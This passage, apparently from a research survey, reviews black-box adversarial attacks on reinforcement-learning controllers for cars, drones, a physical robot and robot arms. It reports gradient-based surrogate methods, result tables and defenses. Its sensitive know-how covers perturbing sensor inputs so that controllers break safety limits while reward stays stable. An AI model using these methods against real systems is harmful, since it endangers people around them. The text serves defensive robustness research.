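The attacker also fits a dynamics model $f$, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. This model learns from the recorded transitions alone. With $\hat\pi$ as the surrogate, the attack then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \hat c\Big(f\big(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t + \delta)\big)\Big).$$

The surrogate chooses an action for the perturbed observation, the dynamics model predicts what that action leads to, and the score rates the prediction. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the perturbed observation $u = o_t + \delta$ is a product of three factors:

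$$\nabla_u = J_{\hat\pi}(u)^\top \, J_f^{(a)}\big(o_t, \hat\pi(u)\big)^\top \, \nabla \hat c(\hat o_{t+1}).$$

From right to left, they measure how the score depends on the predicted observation $\hat o_{t+1}$, how that observation depends on the action, and how the surrogate's action depends on its observation.

Suppose a car is driving at 1.45 meters per second, just below a limit of 1.5. The score rises by 3 for each extra meter per second. One more unit of throttle raises the next speed by 0.5, and the surrogate reduces its throttle by 0.8 for each extra meter per second it observes. The gradient of the score with respect to the reported speed is $-0.8 \times 0.5 \times 3 = -1.2$, so the attacker reports a lower speed to raise the score. With a budget of 0.10, a controller that tries to hold 1.45 will settle at about 1.55 and break the limit.

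The dynamics model receives the true observation $o_t$, because the perturbation does not change the car's real speed. If the model received the perturbed observation, reporting a higher speed would directly raise the predicted speed. In the example, this direct effect would add about 3 to the gradient and turn it positive. The attacker would then report a higher speed, and the real car would slow down.

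At every control step, the attacker runs 25 PGD steps of $\varepsilon/20$ each on its own models and delivers only the final result to the victim. The search extends only one control step ahead, so the attacker cannot plan a sequence of errors.

### Five simulated tasks

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on two cars and two drones from the Bullet-Safety-Gym benchmark and on a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive. An episode in the Bullet tasks lasts 300 steps, so 20 episodes contain 6,000 transitions. A MetaDrive episode lasts up to 1,001 steps. The cost is the number of unsafe steps, and each cost in the table is an average over 50 episodes.

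| Task | What counts as unsafe | Budgets | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | crossing a side boundary | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | crossing a side boundary | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
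| MetaDrive | speeding | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

At the largest budget, the car and the drone in the corridor tasks were unsafe for about 85% of a full episode. Across the 15 conditions (five tasks with three budgets each), the attack caused more violations than random noise in 12, and in seven of those 12 it also beat both of Liu and colleagues' critic-based attacks. It did worse than noise in CarRun at a budget of 0.05 and in DroneRun at 0.05 and 0.10.

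To test whether the learned score matters, Fan and colleagues replaced it with scores trained on shuffled labels, which carry no information about what the expert avoids. This ablation used the victim's own gradients, so it tests the score's contribution but not the whole black-box attack. The last column of the table below shows the cost under the black-box attack in the same tasks. All results use a budget of 0.10.

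| Task | Random noise | Shuffled score, victim's gradients | Learned score, victim's gradients | Learned score, surrogate's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 | 96.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 | 65.6 |

Attacks using the learned score caused between 1.4 and 4.6 times as many violations as attacks using shuffled scores. In CarCircle, the surrogate's gradients worked almost as well as the victim's. In DroneRun, the attack lost three quarters of its effect when it used the surrogate's gradients instead of the victim's, and noise did twice as much damage as the surrogate-based attack. The learned score worked in DroneRun, so the surrogate must have caused the loss.

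A simpler attacker could, without learning a score, push the victim toward any observation unlike the recordings. Fan and colleagues tried three such measures of deviation, using the surrogate's gradients. The learned score beat all three in nine of the 12 Bullet conditions. At a budget of 0.10, the best of the three reached a cost of 62.6 in CarCircle, 17.8 in DroneCircle and 32.3 in CarRun, where it did no better than noise.

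Fan and colleagues did not test a fixed rule. Three of the five tasks have a speed limit, which an attacker could easily guess. Always reporting a speed that is too low by the full budget, as in the example above, might push a controller over the limit without any learned model. At the traffic light, a similar rule did at least as much damage as the copy, so a fixed rule could be a much harder baseline to beat than noise.

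### When reward hides the violations

An operator who monitors only the reward might not notice the attack. In MetaDrive, the return was 246.7 to 255.8 under attack and 256.5 without one. Violations there were also modest, at about 1% of the steps in a full episode. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also found stable reward and rising cost in a white-box attack on teams of agents.

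Fan and colleagues also cite DroneRun, where the return rose from 829 to 964 as the budget and the cost increased. But the return was 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew that would have noticed a drop at every budget.

The total cost can also understate an attack's harm. In DroneCircle, as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of unsafe steps grew from 9% to 26%, and the share of episodes that ended early grew from 4% to 94%. A drone that crashes has no more steps in which to violate a limit, so the cost per episode fell at the larger budgets even though the attack did more harm.

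### Recordings of another policy

The main experiments used recordings of the victim, but recordings of another policy for the same task worked about as well, with a median cost ratio of 1.03 across 11 pairs of policies and three budgets.

This result makes sense because the surrogate is not trained to match the victim's actions, and two safe policies for the same task avoid much the same things. In CarRun, recordings from another policy worked even better than the targets' own. Violations there are rare, and the attacker failed to learn a useful score from the targets' recordings. With the other policy's recordings, the attack raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one target and from 0.0 to 129.8 for another, at a budget of 0.10.

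However, the ratio can be near 1 even if the attacks did not both work. The attack beat noise in only 19 of the 33 conditions when it used the target's own recordings, and in 25 when it used the other policy's recordings. The main experiments, where it beat noise in 12 of 15, therefore probably overstate how reliable the attack is against a newly trained controller.

### A physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot that drives around an indoor track. Its controller takes 130 numbers as input: the forward speed, the rate of turning, and 128 numbers that a separate network computes from the camera image. The attacker changes these inputs directly, which requires access to the robot's software between the camera and the controller. Fan and colleagues did not try to attack through the camera.

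Each run covered a segment of up to 300 steps. The cost is the share of steps in which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus the steps it missed after leaving the track. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 0.1. Two of the attacks that maximize the change in action use the surrogate's gradients, and they differ in how they measure that change.

| Attack | Gradients from | Left the track | Mean cost |
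|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Change in action, squared error | surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Change in action, MAD | surrogate | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Learned score | surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Highest estimated cost | victim and its critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Change in action, squared error | victim | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Learned score | victim | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

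This is some of the clearest evidence that an attack through a surrogate can be more effective than noise. Fan and colleagues tested noise in only five segments at this budget, but if noise were as dangerous as the attack, the chance of no exits in any of the five would be about 1 in 2,000. At a budget of 0.2, noise also caused no exits in nine segments, even when they matched its $\ell_2$ norm to that of the attack. Noise should be weak here because, with 130 inputs, a perfect gradient step can have up to 11 times the effect of noise.

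The learned score made a large difference only when the gradients came from the surrogate. With the victim's gradients, the simpler objective of changing the action worked just as well. Perhaps the score keeps pushing the robot in the same harmful direction, so the effect accumulates even if only part of each perturbation transfers. The runs came from four sessions, and Fan and colleagues did not alternate between the attacks within a session. But with the surrogate's gradients, the learned score caused a higher mean cost than the simpler objective in all four within-session comparisons.

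### Training the controller to react less

State-adversarial regularization, a defense by Zhang and colleagues, builds on their bound on the loss of return. During training, it penalizes a policy for changing its action when its observation changes slightly. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac12 \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big),$$

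where $B(s)$ is the set of allowed perturbed observations. In a task with a simulated humanoid, this defense raised the return under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to as much as 6,074.

Adversarial training instead has the agent practice with perturbed observations, and its variants differ in how they choose the perturbations. Fan and colleagues attacked agents from both families, which Liu and colleagues had released, and fitted new models for each victim. The table shows the cost at a budget of 0.10.

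| Victim | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial training, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial training, random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularization, largest change in action | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularization, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
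| Regularization, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Regularization reduced the cost in every task, but it also greatly lowered some agents' returns. A regularized DroneRun agent earned a return of 553 without an attack, about half the usual 1,137, and Fan and colleagues excluded another because its return was close to zero. Adversarial training helped only in some cases. Its poor results in DroneRun may not be a good measure of the defense, because the attack on the undefended drone was unusually weak.

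Liu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about the two defenses. They trained both agents against their white-box maximum-cost attack. Under that attack in CarCircle, the cost was 91.1 for the regularized agent and 1.4 for the adversarially trained one. Their budget in both training and testing was 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones. Fan and colleagues' budget is two to four times as large, which might explain why adversarial training did badly in their tests, but not why regularization did so well. The regularized CarCircle agent also resisted Fan and colleagues' attack when the attack used the agent's own gradients, with a cost of 7.5, so its protection does not come only from poor transfer. An attack guided by the agent's cost critic might still succeed.

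Driving more cautiously can also help. CarRun agents trained with another safe learning method, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker used the agents' own gradients. Without an attack, their return was 7% to 15% lower than that of the usual agent.

Contaminating the recordings reliably weakened the attack only in DroneCircle, where it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users. The return of an agent trained to imitate them fell from 740 to between −6 and 387. In DroneRun, the large increases in cost occurred at the two smaller budgets, where the attack with clean recordings had done worse than noise, so the increases started from a low level.

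### Recordings of the behavior the attacker wants

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) introduces the Behavior Imitation Attack, which aims to make the victim perform a specific behavior chosen by the attacker. The attack uses recordings of that behavior, such as closing a window that the victim has learned to open.

The attacker trains a second policy, $\nu$, rather than a surrogate of the victim. This policy takes the true state as input and chooses the false one that the victim observes. As in GAIL, a discriminator compares the victim's resulting behavior with the recordings, and $\nu$ earns more reward the harder they are to tell apart. The victim is part of the environment in which $\nu$ learns, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients. However, the victim has to run on false observations throughout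 the training, a requirement that Fan and colleagues' attack avoids.

Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated robot arm, using 20 recorded episodes and a budget of 0.3 on standardized observations. The table shows the reward for the attacker's task in four of the ten cases. In the version with hidden actions, the attacker sees only the victim's observations.

| What the attacker wants | Agent trained to do it | Attack, actions visible | Attack, actions hidden | Random noise |
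|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 4,543 | 3,962 | 4,036 | 947 |
| Open a window | 4,508 | 566 | 557 | 322 |
| Press a handle | 4,546 | 4,631 | 4,627 | 1,865 |
| Unlock a door | 4,690 | 3,336 | 3,123 | 391 |

Hiding the actions hardly mattered, probably because the arm's movements reveal them. The attack mostly failed to make the victim open a window. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that in such cases the victim's normal behavior differs too much from the target behavior. They also found that attacks of this kind work less well on images.

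A white-box PGD attack, which chose each perturbation to match the target behavior at that step alone, reached only 1,666 for closing the window. The learned policy did better because it can prepare for later steps. Fan and colleagues' attack looks one step ahead and might also benefit from planning further.

Most existing defenses are designed to protect the victim's reward, which does not help if the attacker's goal has little to do with that reward. State-adversarial regularization still works, because it limits how far any perturbation can change the behavior. Yamabe and colleagues modified it by multiplying the penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so it is strongest early in an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty at step 200 has 13% of its initial weight. They justify this with a bound on the attacker's gain in which early steps count more, though this is partly because the bound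 also discounts later rewards.

On average, agents with the modified penalty earned 28.2% more reward on their own tasks than agents with the constant one, and in most cases they resisted attacks about equally well. The exception was an attack meant to make the victim close a drawer. It earned a reward of 4 against the constant penalty and 4,860 against the modified one, slightly more than the 4,760 it earned with no defense.

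## How much data the copy needs and how closely it must match

The amount of recorded behavior used to attack finished agents varied widely, from about 720 decisions at the Cologne junction to 500 episodes per agent for the sequence model. The table lists these amounts, the attacker's other resources, how closely the copy matched the victim, and the effect of the attack.

| Attack | Recorded from the victim | Other resources | Match between copy and victim | Effect |
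|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir, Pong | every step while it trained | simulator, rewards | not reported | reward fell below that of an unattacked agent |
| Behzadan and Hsu, CartPole | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | simulator, rewards, practice | not reported | 0.7% to 35% of actions changed |
| Zhao and colleagues, three games | 500 episodes per agent | none | 86% to 97% of next actions (DQN victims) | return fell about as much as under noise |
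| Chen and colleagues (2020), Pong | number not stated | simulator, rewards, 250 shadow agents | measured only in CartPole | 16% to 62% of perturbed frames fooled the victim |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), teams | repeated runs, no limit set | environment, rewards, global state | not reported | most damage in 6 of 8 environments, with noise close |
| Saleh and colleagues, traffic light | 2 episodes | none | 79% of decisions | wait rose from 5.3 to 15.4 s (17.5 s with a fixed rule) |
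| Fan and colleagues, robots | 20 episodes | simulator, rewards, practice | not reported | more violations than noise in 12 of 15 conditions |

The second column doesn't give a fair ranking of the attacks, because the attackers used their recordings for different things. Fan and colleagues' surrogate learned to drive and fly in the simulator, and the recordings only showed it what to avoid, whereas Saleh and colleagues' copy learned everything from the recordings. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and the last column mixes changed actions, lost return, waiting time and safety violations.

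Even the number of steps can overstate how much useful data there is, because consecutive steps are often nearly identical. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the usual guarantee for behavior cloning depends on the number of episodes and does not improve when the episodes get longer. So in the worst case, 720 decisions from two episodes are worth little more than two examples. The traffic-signal copy did much better than this worst case, presumably because traffic varies a lot within an hour.

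Only Behzadan and Hsu measured how attack success changes with the amount of recorded victim behavior. More recordings helped against all three victims, but the copies had also trained in a simulator. Fan and colleagues leave the effect of dataset size to future work.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used far more data, 40,000 trajectories from substitute policies, to train a model that generates perturbations. The attacks in Pong and Qbert were similar whether the recordings came from one, two or three policies, although training took longer to stabilize with several. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that recordings of another policy work about as well as the victim's own. The paper didn't vary the number of trajectories, so it doesn't show whether 4,000 would have been enough.

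### How small errors compound

There is more theory on how much data an imitator needs to play well than on how much an attacker needs. Much of this theory concerns how an imitator's errors compound when it acts alone.

Suppose a copy errs on an average fraction $e$ of the steps in the victim's episodes, each episode lasts $T$ steps, and each step is worth at most one point. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound under which the copy, playing on its own, can score up to about $T^2 e$ points less than the victim. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the bound is 40 points.

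An error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps amounts to an average of 0.2 mistakes per episode. In the worst case, all the mistakes fall on the first step, so the copy loses all 200 points in one episode out of five, or 40 points per episode on average. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the first one still ruins the rest of the episode, the average loss is about 19 points. If each mistake loses only one point, the average loss is 0.2 points.

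Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), teaches the copy to recover:

1. Fit a copy to recordings of the expert.
2. Let the copy play and record the observations it encounters.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take on each of these observations.
4. Add the answers to the recordings, fit a new copy, and repeat.

Apart from a constant, this reduces the loss to $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error rate on the observations that the copies themselves encounter. The number $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return if the expert takes over right after it. With $u = 1$, the loss is 0.2 points. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, $u$ is 200 and the loss is 40 again. In CartPole, a wrong push does no harm while the pole is nearly upright, but it can lose all the remaining reward when the pole is about to tip over.

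The third step of DAgger consists of victim queries, which an attacker who only records the victim cannot make.

### When the quadratic loss does not arise

Foster and colleagues showed that behavior cloning with the log loss, the cross-entropy loss from the first section, often does better than the $T^2$ bound suggests. The simplest case is a deterministic expert that uses the same network at every step.

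Suppose the attacker has 100 recorded episodes and 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is identical to the victim. A candidate that differs from the victim somewhere in 10% of episodes would match all 100 recordings with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates differs this often and still matches every recording is below 3%. A candidate that matches all the recordings therefore almost certainly follows the victim exactly in at least 90% of episodes. If each episode has 200 points at stake, that candidate scores at most 20 points less than the victim on average. This loss grows in proportion to the episode length $T$, not $T^2$.

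The older analysis uses the same 10% as a limit on the error per step and multiplies it by $T^2$, which gives 4,000 points, far more than an episode contains.

In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues scaled the reward so that longer episodes did not offer more total reward. The copy's loss did not grow with episode length, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. The loss can still grow with the square of the episode length when the expert follows a separate rule at each time step, or when it chooses its actions at random, unless the random expert can recover from mistakes with little lost reward.

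The argument also assumes that one of the candidates is identical to the victim. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates the error from having too few recordings from the error that remains when no available policy can reproduce the expert. A better algorithm or more computation cannot remove the second kind. The traffic-signal copy had this problem because of its partial view, so more recordings would probably not have helped it much. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines how such errors can grow over an episode when the learner cannot collect more data.

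### Continuous actions and noisy experts

The result for deterministic experts does not carry over to robots whose actions are continuous. A copy will rarely choose exactly the same torque as the victim, though it can choose exactly the same button. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of a disturbance die out quickly on their own.

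The proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would not imitate the expert. A smooth, deterministic copy that imitates the expert well destabilizes one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, a behavior clone ended up further off course than a policy that did nothing or one that acted at random.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain behavior cloning avoids the problem if the recordings are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends collecting such data deliberately. An attacker who only watches gets such data only if the victim strays from its usual path on its own.

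An owner who makes the agent act at random, as Piazza and Behzadan proposed, may therefore help the attacker by producing more varied recordings. But randomness also makes the underlying policy harder to recover. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when random errors corrupt the expert's actions, the number of recordings needed to recover its clean behavior can grow exponentially with episode length. If 5% of actions are corrupted, only about one 200-step episode in 28,500 is free of errors. This matters most to an attacker who wants to play as well as the clean policy. For an attacker who only needs gradients, the wider range of observations could outweigh the lost precision, though nobody seems to have tested this.

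### Why the attack makes the recordings less useful

As Zhao and colleagues suspected, a successful attack can quickly drive the victim into situations that are not in the recordings.

If an attack changes 10% of the victim's actions at random times, the chance that it has changed none of the first 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. In the other 88% of episodes, the state has already begun to depart from the course it would have taken without the attack. The copy's accuracy on recordings of unattacked episodes is then a poor guide to how well it will predict the victim's actions for the rest of the episode.

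How much the copy's errors in unfamiliar situations matter depends on the task. A CartPole victim that makes several wrong pushes in a row soon drops the pole, so the copy doesn't have to be accurate for long. In a game where the victim easily recovers, it soon returns to familiar situations. The attacker has the most trouble when the victim neither fails nor recovers, as when a robot keeps driving on an unfamiliar part of the track.

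The attacker can partly solve this problem by continuing to record during the attack. If the victim's actions are visible, the attacker can add each perturbed observation and the victim's response to the training data. The effect resembles DAgger, except that the victim itself visits the new situations. Behzadan and Munir's replica kept learning from the victim's perturbed transitions in this way, whereas the later attacks in the table used copies trained in advance.

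### Querying a victim without its environment

An attacker who can query the victim but has no recordings or simulator must make up the observations to send it. Realistic observations are hard to produce by chance, and Papernot and colleagues' substitute model learned nothing useful from random noise.

Stealthy Imitation, a policy-stealing method from 2024, searches for realistic inputs by using the fact that the victim is harder to imitate on the kind of input it normally receives than on other input, possibly because many controllers respond to extreme inputs in a simple way, such as applying full throttle. The attacker first guesses the range of normal observations, queries the victim on samples from that range, and fits a copy to the answers. A learned reward model then helps move the guess closer to the observations the victim normally receives.

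On several control tasks with many inputs, this method beat earlier ones that also work without data. Its developers also found a countermeasure that makes it much less effective. The method reduces the need for recordings, but the attacker must query the victim for every training example, so most of the attackers in the table could not have used it.

### Matching return, actions or gradients

Of the two goals of model theft described earlier, accuracy concerns the copy's return and fidelity concerns its actions. An observation attack depends on a third kind of match, between the copy's gradients and the victim's.

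Methods that help a copy earn a high return can make its gradients useless. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) studies policies that choose several actions at once and carry them out without observing again. In the worst case, an ordinary copy's error doubles with every step, growing about a million-fold over 20 steps. Choosing five actions at a time reduces this growth to the order of 1,300-fold. A policy that acts on an observation from a few steps earlier achieves the same reduction.

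Such a delayed policy might imitate very well, but its next action does not depend on the current observation. The gradient with respect to that observation is therefore zero, so FGSM produces no perturbation. Zhao and colleagues' sequence model may have had a milder form of this problem.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Even perfect action agreement is not enough. Suppose every observation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which are equal in all the recordings. The victim pushes right when $x > 0$, and the copy pushes right when $y > 0$. They agree on every recorded step, and the copy would earn the victim's full return as long as $x$ and $y$ stayed equal.

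Suppose the observation is $(0.03, 0.03)$ and the attacker has a budget of 0.05. The copy ignores $x$, so an attacker following its gradient changes only $y$, which gives $(0.03, -0.02)$. The copy now pushes left, but the victim still pushes right, and no larger budget would change that. Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.05 on each input would make the victim push left half of the time.

A copy that pushes right when $x + y > 0$ fits the recordings equally well. An attacker following its gradient lowers both inputs to $(-0.02, -0.02)$, and the victim pushes left. The attacker cannot tell from the recordings which of the two copies is better, however many recordings there are. A single step in which $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs would show which is better, so the variety of the recordings can matter more than their number.

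In this simple case, training would probably produce the useful copy. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount whenever the two inputs are equal, so a linear copy that starts with weights near zero ends up using both about equally. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network. An Atari agent, for example, receives successive frames that are nearly identical, so the victim may rely on the newest frame while the copy relies on an older one.

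### How closely the gradients must match

The usual measure of the match between two gradients $g$ and $\hat g$ is their cosine similarity:

$$R = \frac{g \cdot \hat g}{\|g\|_2\,\|\hat g\|_2}.$$

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the example, it is 0 for the copy that uses only $y$ and 0.71 for the copy that uses both inputs. It is 0.99 for the two-input copy in the first section, which agreed with its victim on about 95% of observations.

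*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested this measure on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. Pairs of classifiers whose gradients aligned more closely on ordinary images also produced more similar perturbations. The damage also depends on the size of the victim's gradient. If it is small, the victim's output hardly changes even when the attacker knows the right direction in which to perturb the input.

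On images, a copy can beat random noise even if its gradient doesn't have a high cosine similarity $R$ with the victim's. For a roughly linear victim with $d$ inputs, a perturbation along the copy's gradient moves the victim's score $R$ times as far as the best perturbation of the same $\ell_2$ norm. Random noise of that norm typically moves it only $1/\sqrt d$ times as far, and may raise or lower it. The table shows what a copy with $R = 0.25$ would achieve.

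| Victim | Inputs | Similarity at which the copy only equals noise | Effect of a copy with $R = 0.25$, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole agent | 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 times |
| Traffic-signal controller | 16 | 0.25 | 1 time |
| Physical robot | 130 | 0.09 | 2.9 times |
| Atari agent, one frame | 7,056 | 0.01 | 21 times |

So the same copy could be worse than useless on a small task and very effective on images. Under a per-coordinate budget, FGSM can do better than would be expected from the cosine similarity, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. The gradient of the copy that uses both $x$ and $y$ has a similarity of only 0.71 to the victim's, but its FGSM perturbation works as well as one computed from the victim's gradient.

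An attacker cannot compute $R$ without the victim's gradients, but a researcher who trained the victim can compute it quickly, without running any attacks. The result would show, for example, whether Zhao and colleagues' Pong model had useful gradients or their victim was simply fragile.

### Transfer between imitation methods

An attacker must also choose how to train the copy. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether perturbations transfer between robot policies trained by different imitation methods. The policies imitate human operators, so none is a copy of another. They control a simulated robot arm using images from two cameras and a few readings of the arm's position.

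The five methods were:

- plain behavior cloning, which predicts one action from the observation;
- LSTM-GMM, which remembers earlier observations and predicts several possible actions with their probabilities;
- implicit behavior cloning (IBC), which scores many candidate actions and takes the best;
- Diffusion Policy, which turns random numbers into a sequence of actions by removing noise step by step;
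- VQ-BET, a transformer that builds its movements from a learned set of codes.

For each source policy, Kalra and colleagues computed one fixed pattern that increases the policy's error on recorded images. They added this pattern to every image the target policy received, with a budget of 0.0625, or 16 of 256 brightness levels. The baseline was a random pattern with the same budget. The arm had to lift a cube (Lift), move a soda can to another bin (Can) or fit a square nut onto a rod (Square).

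The table shows how often the target policy still completed the task, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The fourth column gives the range over patterns from the four other methods. The last column gives the result for patterns from another policy trained separately with the same method.

| Task | Target | Random pattern | Patterns from other methods | Pattern from the same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
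| Lift | Plain cloning | 100% | 93–100% | 77% |
| Lift | LSTM-GMM | 41% | 11–34% | 23% |
| Lift | Diffusion Policy | 100% | 99–100% | 97% |
| Lift | VQ-BET | 100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Can | Plain cloning | 72% | 1–47% | 2% |
| Can | LSTM-GMM | 83% | 11–57% | 48% |
| Can | Diffusion Policy | 99% | 31–88% | 0% |
| Can | VQ-BET | 93% | 50–91% | 30% |
| Square | Plain cloning | 64% | 4–63% | 7% |
| Square | LSTM-GMM | 41% | 0–4% | 0% |
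| Square | Diffusion Policy | 96% | 87–93% | 12% |
| Square | VQ-BET | 68% | 22–47% | 10% |

(The table omits IBC as a target. It almost never completed Can or Square even without an attack, and on Lift the patterns from other methods did no more harm than the random one.)

On Can and Square, patterns from other methods did more damage than the random pattern against all four targets, although some differences are tiny. On Lift, they had almost no effect except against LSTM-GMM. Kalra and colleagues report that transfer reduced success on Lift by up to 88%, based on LSTM-GMM's drop from 95% to 11%. But the random pattern alone lowered its success to 41%, so more than half of that reduction did not require a surrogate. The LSTM-GMM results on Lift also varied a lot between runs.

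Transfer between two methods can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In Square, the pattern computed on Diffusion Policy cut plain cloning's success rate to 4%, while the pattern computed on plain cloning left Diffusion Policy's at 93%. For every target in Can and Square, the strongest pattern from another method was the one computed on Diffusion Policy, so Diffusion Policy is a good first choice for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's method.

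Using the same method as the victim usually helped, but in Can, an LSTM-GMM victim still succeeded 48% of the time against the pattern from another LSTM-GMM policy and 11% of the time against the one from Diffusion Policy. All five methods use a ResNet-18 to process images, which may partly explain why the patterns transfer. Kalra and colleagues did not test policies with different image networks, so an attacker who guesses the victim's image network wrong might do considerably worse.
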